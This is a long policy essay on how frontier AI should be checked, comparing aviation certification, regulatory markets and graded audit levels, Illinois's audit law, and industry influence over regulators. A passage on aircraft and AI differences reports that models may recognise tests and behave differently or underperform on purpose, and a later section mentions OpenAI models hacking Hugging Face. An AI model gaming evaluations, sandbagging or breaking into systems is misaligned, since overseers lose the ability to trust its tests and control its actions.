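Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at OpenAI when he and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, wrote their paper. They concluded from the 737 MAX that governments face intense pressure to hand regulation over to companies, even where lives are at stake, and that any delegation needs proper, adequately funded government oversight. They cite an inspector general's finding that an FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 people had reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year.

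They imagined one or more aircraft makers spinning off a safety company under FAA oversight, rather than concluding that the government should do all the checking itself. The company's goal might be to guarantee that a new aircraft was safe and that typical pilots could learn to fly it within a day. Such a company would have had good reason to test how pilots handled MCAS, and its staff would not have answered to a manager who wanted the plane approved quickly.

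This is an improvement on Boeing checking itself, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because Boeing would have been the new company's customer. An independent firm would also have needed the right to see what Boeing kept from the FAA, such as the simulator results from 2012. The 737 MAX is therefore good evidence that a checker needs independence and full access, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the checker should be public or private.

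### Where aircraft and AI models differ

Aircraft engineers work to detailed published regulations, but AI has no agreed standard for what counts as a dangerous capability, and evaluators often don't state the criteria for passing a test. Any standard may also go out of date quickly. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out that ChatGPT switched underlying models and then gained the ability to handle images, all in less than a year. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards and have auditors examine how a company develops its models as well as the finished product. The lack of standards makes an FAA for AI harder to build, but it doesn't justify letting companies check themselves, because a company that faces no outside standard has more room to decide in its own favor.

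An airliner also needs a certificate to carry passengers, and its maker can read the rules for getting one, but no federal statute requires a certificate for an AI model. ARI says the administration has been stopping releases on "unspecified criteria", and the Cato Institute (2026) cites an Axios report that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing. If the criteria are secret, the public cannot tell what passing means, and officials can favor one company over another without anyone being able to prove it. Anthropic's proposal tries to prevent this by requiring equal treatment and a fast route to court. On this point, the comparison with aviation supports a published legal standard, regardless of who applies it.

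Investigators have learned which aviation precautions work from a long record of accidents. AI has no comparable record, so it is hard to say how much any particular test of a model reduces the risk, and a model's certificate would deserve less trust than an aircraft's. If a government waited for such a record before acting, disasters would have to happen first. Brundage and colleagues observe that strict oversight of other industries often began only after a major disaster.

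An approved aircraft design changes slowly, and its maker needs permission for major changes. An AI company can quickly change how risky a product is by connecting it to a new tool or loosening a filter, even if the underlying model stays the same. A certificate issued at release could soon be out of date, which is a reason to monitor products continuously. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly, so a mistaken approval may be easier to correct than in aviation. The company can't do this once it has published the model's weights for anyone to copy.

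The victims also differ. Most people who die in an airliner crash are passengers or crew, and airlines have strong reasons to avoid buying unsafe planes. Someone killed by a biological weapon built with AI may never have used AI. The developer's customers have less reason to insist on protecting such people, so the market will do less to keep the developer careful, which strengthens the case for an outside check.

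Finally, unlike an aircraft, an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently. Clark and Hadfield mention a precedent from the car industry, where software detected official emissions tests and adjusted the engine to pass them, as in the Volkswagen scandal. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model might learn such behavior in training without anyone intending it. Brundage and colleagues expect models to become more likely to underperform deliberately as they grow more capable. A government inspector's tests would be just as vulnerable as the company's. Checkers would need to look inside the model, study how the company trained it and watch how it behaves after release.

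### Three ways to organize the checking

The design closest to the FAA is a *public inspectorate*. Congress sets the standard or tells an agency to do so. Before release, a company hands over its model and records, government employees run their own tests, and the agency allows, restricts or blocks the release. The company cannot choose or fire its inspector. Anthropic says a government agency able to do this work would be ideal and could eventually replace private evaluators.

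Pressure could still reach inspectors through their own managers, as it did at the FAA, or through Congress and the White House. Anthropic's suggested limits on the agency would make political favoritism harder. But an agency that is not allowed to act on its own assessment could not stop a model if its staff spotted a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed.

In Clark and Hadfield's *regulatory markets*, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every company must buy regulation from one of them. Each private regulator devises its own methods, makes rules for its customers and can fine them. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke the license of a regulator whose customers fall short. The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency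 while meeting the same safety goals. Clark and Hadfield hoped that the prospect of profit would draw money and engineers into regulation.

Clark and Hadfield acknowledge the obvious danger that a company will pick the most lenient regulator. They cite research on the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which recovered from damage to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. They propose that the government check the results and be prepared to revoke licenses. They found a hopeful example in a program under which private auditors inspect medical device makers for regulators in five countries, and officials go along on some inspections to watch the auditors. Between January 2017 and August 2018, the number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 to 2,711. That shows manufacturers liked having one audit instead of several, but Clark and Hadfield thought it too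 early to say how well the program worked.

This design would be hard to apply to frontier AI. Clark and Hadfield pictured five or ten regulators serving perhaps 1,000 companies, and they warned that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three regulators. Six companies signed the September accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. The government would also struggle to measure results, because AI-assisted epidemics that have not happened can't be counted the way car crashes can. It would have to judge the private regulators' methods instead, which takes the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

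The third design grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), and a public or private auditor could audit at any level.

| Level | What the auditor does | What could still go unnoticed | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, with limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
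| AAL-2 | Spends months on documents and staff interviews, and repeats some of the company's tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | During 2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Works for years with access to all models and to internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Early 2027 at best |
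| AAL-4 | Monitors continuously, with several teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Late 2027 at best |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The history of MCAS suggests that audits at those levels could miss a lot. An AAL-1 auditor, who relies heavily on the company's statements, would probably have accepted Boeing's outdated figure of 0.6 degrees for how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. An AAL-2 auditor might have caught the discrepancy, but only if the sample included flight controls. Only something like an AAL-3 audit, which includes access to internal messages, would have had a good chance of finding the minutes in which Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS differently to outsiders.

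The three designs also give the company different amounts of power over its checker.

| Design | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who can dismiss the checker | How undue pressure could return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public inspectorate | The agency | Taxpayers, or all companies through compulsory fees | Agency managers; Congress can also cut the budget | Managers overrule inspectors; officials hope for industry jobs |
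| Regulatory market | The company, from those with a license | The company | The company, by switching; the government, by revoking the license | Regulators go easy to win customers |
| AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit | Usually the company | Usually the company | The company, by hiring someone else next time | Auditors want repeat business and continued access |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit | Not settled for AAL-3; independent selection at AAL-4 | Someone other than the company | The funder, or an oversight body that withdraws accreditation | Auditors grow close to the staff over the years |

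Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed something between these designs. Frontier companies would pay for a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. It would test models that companies volunteered up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* objects that this puts measurement inside the institutions being measured. Joint funding is not necessarily a problem, since the nuclear industry's inspectors are jointly funded too, and a single body would prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient tester. The bigger worry is that testing would be voluntary, so a company could hold back the model that most needed it.

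Amodei has since called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions. This would give evaluators much better access, but those who spend years among a company's staff would be prone to cultural capture.

### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois has already adopted a form of private auditing. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on July 6, 2026 that, according to Dougherty (2026), contains the country's first requirement for annual independent audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the law's most significant departure from its counterparts in California and New York.

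The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's proposal. Starting January 1, 2028, each developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes any material departures from the law's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a copy of the report and send another copy to the state. It may first redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from both copies.

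The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. But the company still selects and pays its auditor, as in Gujarat before the reform, and the audit provisions do not stop it from hiring a more lenient one the next year. Anthropic's proposal offers a better solution to this "evaluator shopping". An agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and a common fund could pay them.

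The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework covering the required subjects, followed it and made the required disclosures. It does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough or a model is safe, so a company with undemanding thresholds could pass easily. Boeing's designees had a similar problem when they noticed dangers that broke no specific requirement. An unfavorable audit does not in itself block a release. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

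Even so, auditors have a legal right to information, while most evaluators of AI models have had to rely on the company's goodwill. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the September accord have no such right.

### Too few people to do the checking

MultiState notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The pool of qualified people is small, and many own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares, but would let recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction, because a long ban on these employees might leave too few experts.

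Governments have the same difficulty. In 2020 Clark and Hadfield wrote that the people designing AI regulation in the public sector had mostly trained in the humanities and social sciences, and that few technical experts joined them. They also noted that the National Science Foundation, a major public funder of American research, spent roughly $6 billion on all subjects in 2017, while Google's parent company alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development. Those figures are old, and the American and British governments have since set up institutes that test frontier models. But governments still have to compete with the companies for the same specialists.

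Even with private auditors, the government needs people who can tell a good audit from a bad one. The FAA's thinly staffed Boeing office could not judge the work of the designees it oversaw. Licensing private regulators would not lighten the government's load much either, because there are only about half a dozen frontier developers to watch. A small team of government experts might achieve more by repeating a random sample of the private auditors' tests, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat, than by testing every model itself.

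## How companies influence the people who write and enforce rules

Even a well-staffed agency would get much of its knowledge about AI from the companies it oversees. Those companies also spend money on elections and research, hire former officials, and help decide which problems current officials work on.

### What 17 experts described

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 online interviews with people who follow American AI policy closely. The lead author held the interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, grantmakers and think tank staff. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British organizations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose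 AI, and they promised anonymity so that people would speak freely. Interviewees gave their views on what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. They then reviewed a table of possible channels of influence, added any that were missing and picked out the most important.

Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews and advocacy, which includes lobbying, private meetings and social events, in 13. They mentioned influence over academics in 10, companies' management of information in nine, and the status of industry figures and influence over the media in seven each. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time. One mentioned procedural delay, and one mentioned flooding officials with information.

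Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, the danger that Sacks and other followers of Stigler emphasize. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured.

These counts show which channels informed outsiders noticed, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a rule. The researchers did not choose interviewees at random, and the table they showed them may have prompted some answers. A company lobbyist might have described the same meetings differently. The interviews took place before the industry's heavy spending on the 2026 elections, so the low count for donations is probably out of date.

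| Channel | What the company supplies | What the official gains | How the rule can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | A description of the problem and a ready-made solution | A starting point on an unfamiliar subject | It covers the risks the company prefers to discuss |
| Lobbying and election money | Arguments, draft wording, campaign spending | Help with drafting and with winning elections | It gains exemptions, loses duties or never passes |
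| Technical information | Test results and explanations of its own choosing | Facts the agency cannot easily get elsewhere | It asks only for what the company is willing to report |
| Research funding | Grants, data, computing power | Expert studies to rely on | It neglects risks that few people have studied |
| Staff movement | Future jobs, or experts for government posts | Better pay later, or skilled colleagues now | Officials avoid upsetting a possible employer |
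| Shared outlook | Friendship, prestige, invitations | Standing among people they admire | Strict proposals come to seem naive |

### Setting the agenda

A company that persuades officials to see a problem its way may never need to argue over the wording of a rule. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Another complained that the focus on generated text and images distracted from AI in policing, surveillance and the military.

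Companies can also offer their own practices as a model for the law. In early 2024, some interviewees expected Anthropic's safety framework and the voluntary commitments to the White House to be used this way. California and Illinois have since built laws around published safety frameworks, and these laws let each company choose its own thresholds. Legislators may simply have thought this was a good idea, and Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation can be beneficial.

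*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 tactics and found 249 instances. In 16 articles someone argued that regulation stifles innovation, and in 15 someone complained of red tape. The study is more useful as a catalog of tactics than as a measure of how common they are. The researchers picked 25 of the articles from a collection about capture, and lobbying turned up in 40 percent of those but in only 3 percent of the other 75, which came from Reuters. Two people read each article, and before discussing it they chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100. The list also includes breaking copyright and privacy law, which is not a way of influencing the people who write rules.

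### Lobbying, drafting and election money

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly triple its earlier level, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years. These figures come from a *Financial Times* analysis of public filings, reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Spending by the major AI companies jumped again that quarter (Project On Government Oversight, 2026, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*).

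The totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and for Google or Meta much of their lobbying has little to do with AI safety. The totals also don't measure most of what makes lobbying effective. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that members of Congress feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub, and that governments often defer to what appears to be the industry's consensus. Trade associations can create that appearance, and large members may have more say than small ones in what an association supports. Interviewees said these associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, even though some of their members publicly supported it.

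Companies sometimes help draft the rules. The European Union invited them to help write a code of practice for general-purpose AI under its AI Act. Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional. In the United States, according to Zuckerberg, the heads of AI companies drafted the principles of the September 2026 accord.

Much larger sums have gone into elections. A *super PAC* is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. "Dark money" groups can spend on elections without naming their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put the total given to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterm elections at more than $180 million. The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's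 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. That total is about 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

Not all of the $180 million is meant to oppose regulation. Super PACs backed by OpenAI and by Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, a16z, aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). But in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Spending on both sides can still have the same effect, because a legislator planning an AI bill now has to consider how several very rich companies will react.

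### Control of technical information

Companies know things about their models that officials can't find out for themselves, and they choose what to share. Interviewees pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies disclosed little about their training data. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with a company over technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics. Companies also promote examples of responsible use that make regulation look unnecessary. Dickinson expects officials' dependence on companies for information to favor the largest companies, and cites Metcalf's argument that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture.

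A company can also use the limits of that knowledge to argue against prescriptive rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies describe the science of testing models for danger. In their safety frameworks, companies present these tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but when governments propose binding rules, the same companies emphasize how immature the science is. In 2024 Amodei wrote of a California bill that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that the government should help the science mature. In Yew and Judge's account, the call for more research keeps attention on voluntary standards.

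The two positions are less contradictory than they may seem, because a company can revise a poor test in a week, while a legislature may take years to correct one it has written into law. The science was immature, and Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety work is ineffective. Their argument is stronger against a company that keeps asking for delay as the tests improve. Anthropic's record on this is mixed, because in June 2026 it proposed a federal law with compulsory testing.

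Companies do not appear to overwhelm officials with technical evidence in their comments on proposed AI rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

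More than half of all commenters cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 made 55 percent of these self-citations. The 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Tran and colleagues conclude that the danger of commenters feeding regulators their own evidence comes from a few organizations, not from industry as a whole.

This is good evidence that businesses are not overwhelming agencies with citations. It doesn't show that they lack influence, because the researchers could not measure what regulators did with the comments. A company with a well-known model may not need citations to get attention, and it can make its technical case in a private meeting. The earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is mixed. Some studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, but in a study of 854 federal rules, about two thirds of agencies' references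 to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Funding of research

Officials who distrust a company's own account can turn to academics, but many academics depend on the same companies. Research on the largest models takes computing power that few universities can afford. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which awards grants for work on evaluating frontier models, and Meta has funded university research on tests for language models. A company can gain influence without paying anyone to change their mind, because it can give money, data and a larger audience to researchers who already agree with it.

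Funding can also affect which risks researchers study. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found 10 on threats to users' thinking and mental health, such as chatbot addiction or the loss of skills, though the count depends on their choice of keywords. They suggest industry's hold on academic research as one of five causes. Their other explanations are at least as plausible, since mental harm is hard to measure and academics prefer problems on which they can publish quickly. Whatever the reason, a legislature looking for evidence on chatbot addiction would find little at these conferences.

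### Movement of staff

Companies that hire former officials gain their contacts and their knowledge of how rules were made. The hope of such a job may also make officials more lenient while they are still in office. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs known as a critic of the technology industry, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the AI Act. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. O's change of position after joining Mistral is striking, but neither case proves that the official favored the company while in office.

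Birhane and colleagues found 10 prominent cases of such movement in their articles, six of them in the United States. In four of the 10, officials held a stake in a company while in office. That is a more direct conflict of interest than a possible future job, because the official's decisions can immediately affect the value of the stake.

Companies have also funded the salaries of technical experts in some congressional offices. A former staffer said that technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because the experts protect the industry or because they spot rules that would not work. Experts in the study disagreed about how much staff movement mattered in early 2024, but several expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret.

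### Shared outlook

Cultural capture, in which companies gain influence through status rather than money or secrets, is in its early stages in the AI industry. One interviewee said that elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" and so come to repeat the executive's views. Company leaders sometimes dismiss outside critics as people who have never built anything, which makes a job in the industry look like the only real qualification.

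The evidence for this channel is weaker than for the others because it consists mostly of impressions. No interviewee thought American regulators had come to identify with the AI industry the way some financial regulators had with banks before 2008.

### When the government has the leverage

The government also influences the companies. In its June 2026 executive order on early access to frontier models, the Trump administration called for a "voluntary framework" and said it was not requiring licenses. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used its export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In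 November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

The government may have had good safety reasons for holding these models back. But a company whose next release depends on officials' goodwill has an incentive to avoid criticizing them and to agree to requests that have no legal basis. Officials could also go easy on a company that pleases them and delay its rival. Government leverage would then start to produce capture.

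Courts offer some protection. Anthropic sued after the Defense Department designated it a supply chain risk, in a dispute that raised questions such as whether the military should use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, 2026, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts. But a court needs a formal decision to review, so a company that delays a release at an official's request has much less to challenge in court.

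### From influence to capture

Influence becomes capture when companies' efforts change or block a rule in the industry's favor and against the public interest. The AI Act's treatment of open-source software is a useful test case. In 2021 Google told the European Union that the law should "make clear that open-source software is out of scope". The final act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses, unless they are high-risk or fall under the act's bans or transparency rules.

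The rule changed in the industry's favor. Because people disagree about what counts as open source, a company may gain from the exemption by stretching the term. Critics say Meta did this with its Llama models. It is harder to show that companies caused the change. Yew and Judge document what Google asked for and what the law now contains, but academics and small developers also had reason to want an exemption, and lawmakers might have granted one anyway.

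It is also debatable whether the exemption harms the public. Anyone can study an openly released model, but its developer can't recall it if it proves dangerous. The act still covers high-risk systems, which limits any harm. Companies probably influenced the exemption, but this evidence doesn't show regulatory capture.

The same test is harder to apply in Washington, where the industry's biggest success may be that a law didn't pass, which leaves no final text to compare with an earlier draft. Congress also fails to pass most bills for reasons unrelated to lobbying. And people disagree about what the public interest requires. Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation.

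Accusations of capture can help companies that want no rules. *reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends equal skepticism toward companies that argue for regulation and companies that argue against it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to threaten established groups such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, which could also try to use a central AI regulator to serve their own interests.

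### The need for expertise, and some remedies

Companies reply that officials can't write sensible rules without them, and this is largely true. Wei and colleagues consider industry participation inevitable and desirable, because regulators learn from it how the technology works. A company may also help in good faith, since badly designed rules hurt business. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. The officials gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company.

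Policymakers need industry's knowledge, which is a reason to listen to companies but not to rely on them alone. The remedy Wei and colleagues stress most is building expertise in government and civil society, including public computing resources that would let academics work without company help. Independent funding would also make auditors and think tanks freer to disagree with the industry. One interviewee wanted outside groups involved before anyone drafts a law, because the first draft largely determines what is debated.

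Limits on where officials can work after leaving government would reduce the temptation of an industry job. But limits that are too strict will put off the technical experts that governments already struggle to hire, so governments may also have to offer better pay. Birhane and colleagues, drawing on experience with the tobacco, drug and oil industries, also want binding rules for how officials deal with companies.

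Most of the experts doubted disclosure would be enough. One thought publishing lobbyists' meetings with legislators would help only slightly. Disclosure would do more to limit the government's own leverage, because companies and the public could compare each decision with published release criteria. Many interviewees saw no targeted remedy for shared outlook, though Wei and colleagues suggest recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds and making them aware of the problem.

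## Why a company might ask to be regulated

Businesses usually lobby for weaker rules or none, so a company that asks for stricter ones invites suspicion. It may be afraid of what it is building, or unable to slow down unless its rivals do too. It may want to keep newcomers out, follow one federal rule instead of many state ones, face fewer lawsuits, or win the public's trust. Executives can have several of these motives at once and might make the same speech whichever mattered most, but they would want a somewhat different law depending on the motive.

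### Fear and the race with rivals

A company that thinks its product could kill people has an obvious reason to want safety rules. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, well before Anthropic existed and had a market position to protect. According to the software developer Simon Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government on July 28, 2026, to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Their request is good evidence that their fear is real, but their companies could still be seeking an advantage.

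The headline of Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, suggests that Sacks wanted to know why companies that fear their own product need the government's permission to slow down. A simple model from game theory offers one answer. Two labs each choose whether to rush or to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The invented scores below show how well each lab does, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

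| | Lab B paces | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by rushing. If Lab B rushes, Lab A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by rushing. Lab A therefore gains 1 by rushing whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. Both rush and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced.

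Suppose a law imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any lab that rushes. Rushing alone then yields 2.5, which is less than the 3 from pacing together. Rushing alongside a rival yields 0.5, which is less than the 1 from pacing alone. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, because it outweighs the advantage of rushing. Both labs then pace and get 3 each, and neither incurs the penalty. A lab can therefore sincerely want a law against something it is doing now. If the regulator caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 2.

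In 2023 an open letter asked every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). That fits the model, though some labs may simply have thought a pause unnecessary. Labs do sometimes slow down alone. Besides Anthropic's six-week delay, OpenAI halted parts of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. These short pauses may set a lab back less than pausing does in the model. An American penalty would do little to restrain a third lab in China.

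The model treats the two labs as equals, but Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A rule that froze every lab would suit the leader, however dangerous the technology was, while one that limited only the most capable models would restrain the leader first and let the others catch up.

### Barriers to entry

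Suppose a safety law costs every AI firm $20 million a year in tests, audits and reports. That is 0.03 percent of revenue for a firm with annual revenue of $60 billion, slightly less than the annual rate Anthropic had reached by August 2026. For a startup with annual revenue of $40 million, it is half of revenue, and the startup might close or sell itself.

If such startups would otherwise have taken 1 percent of the large firm's revenue, their loss preserves $600 million in sales, which yields $120 million in profit at a 20 percent margin. After subtracting the $20 million it spent, the firm is $100 million better off. It would break even if the law preserved only $100 million in sales, or about a sixth of 1 percent of its revenue.

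A company can gain from a rule that makes its own business more expensive, as long as the rule burdens its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy *raising rivals' costs* in a 1983 article. They thought it could work better than a price war, in which the attacker loses money at once and may never earn it back. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal producer accused large, mechanized mining companies of agreeing with the miners' union on wages that smaller, more labor-intensive mines could not afford.

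If the law exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing and competes as before. The large firm still pays the $20 million but no longer preserves any sales, so its $100 million gain becomes a $20 million loss. If keeping out startups was its only reason to support the law, the firm should now oppose it.

An exemption leaves some advantages in place. A firm earning $600 million would spend 3.3 percent of its revenue on compliance, a hundred times the large firm's share. An exemption also doesn't help a large competitor whose products have more difficulty meeting the rules. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the commentator Erick Erickson argues that Meta, whose models anyone can download, has the most to lose from Anthropic's proposals. For example, Meta could not obey an order to recall a dangerous model once people had downloaded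 it. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for downloadable models while addressing their particular risks.

### Sacks's objection and where to draw the line

Sacks argues that safety rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He contrasts these labs with businesses, which are now building many small custom models. If every model needed its own audit, a company with 50 small models would pay for 50 audits. Sacks has also warned that an agency for approving models, which he calls "a DMV for AI", would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

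Sacks made the "DMV" remark in August in response to a post by Amodei, who had written that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Amodei said many of the rules it had supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn concedes that large companies find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labor rules. The comparison is of limited use because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten American firms building them. Adding $20 million to a $1 billion project raises its cost by only 2 percent, so at the frontier the price of computing power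 keeps out far more competitors than an audit would.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which companies count as frontier companies. In October, Sacks wrote that some ideas in an Anthropic-written bill circulating in Congress could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Leading models take about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

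Sacks has a point about any fixed computing threshold, because as computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross it each year even if the frontier has moved far beyond them. Ball made the same criticism in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* and preferred to regulate frontier companies rather than individual models. Anthropic's June framework moved in that direction by adding a test of revenue or research spending, so a startup could cross the computing threshold and still be exempt. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a law that uses the computing threshold alone.

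But an exemption for small developers could leave some dangerous models unregulated. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Ball expects an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so a small firm may soon be able to build what only the largest companies can build now. A threshold based on what a model can do would catch these models better, but somebody would have to test a startup's model to find out whether it was exempt. If the startup had to pay for those tests, some of the barrier to small firms would return.

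### One rule, fewer lawsuits and public trust

A company that already faces laws in California, New York and Illinois may ask Congress for a single national law because following one set of rules is cheaper. It may also hope that Congress will be more lenient than the states. American carmakers dropped their opposition to federal exhaust limits in the 1960s, when California had adopted its own and other states were considering theirs. In 1967 Congress barred every state except California from setting separate standards for new cars. A federal AI law would give companies a national standard, but it would spare them from stricter state laws only if it barred states from exceeding that standard.

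Regulation can also protect a company from lawsuits if obeying the rules reduces what it owes to people it harms. Ball's proposal would protect AI developers from some claims if they accept outside oversight. Erickson finds it suspicious that Amodei's September essay called for audits but did not mention product liability. Erickson reasons that an audit costs a large company about the same whether its model harms one person or a million, while liability grows with the damage. He is right about the incentive, but the omission proves little, because calling for audits without mentioning liability leaves the existing right to sue unchanged.

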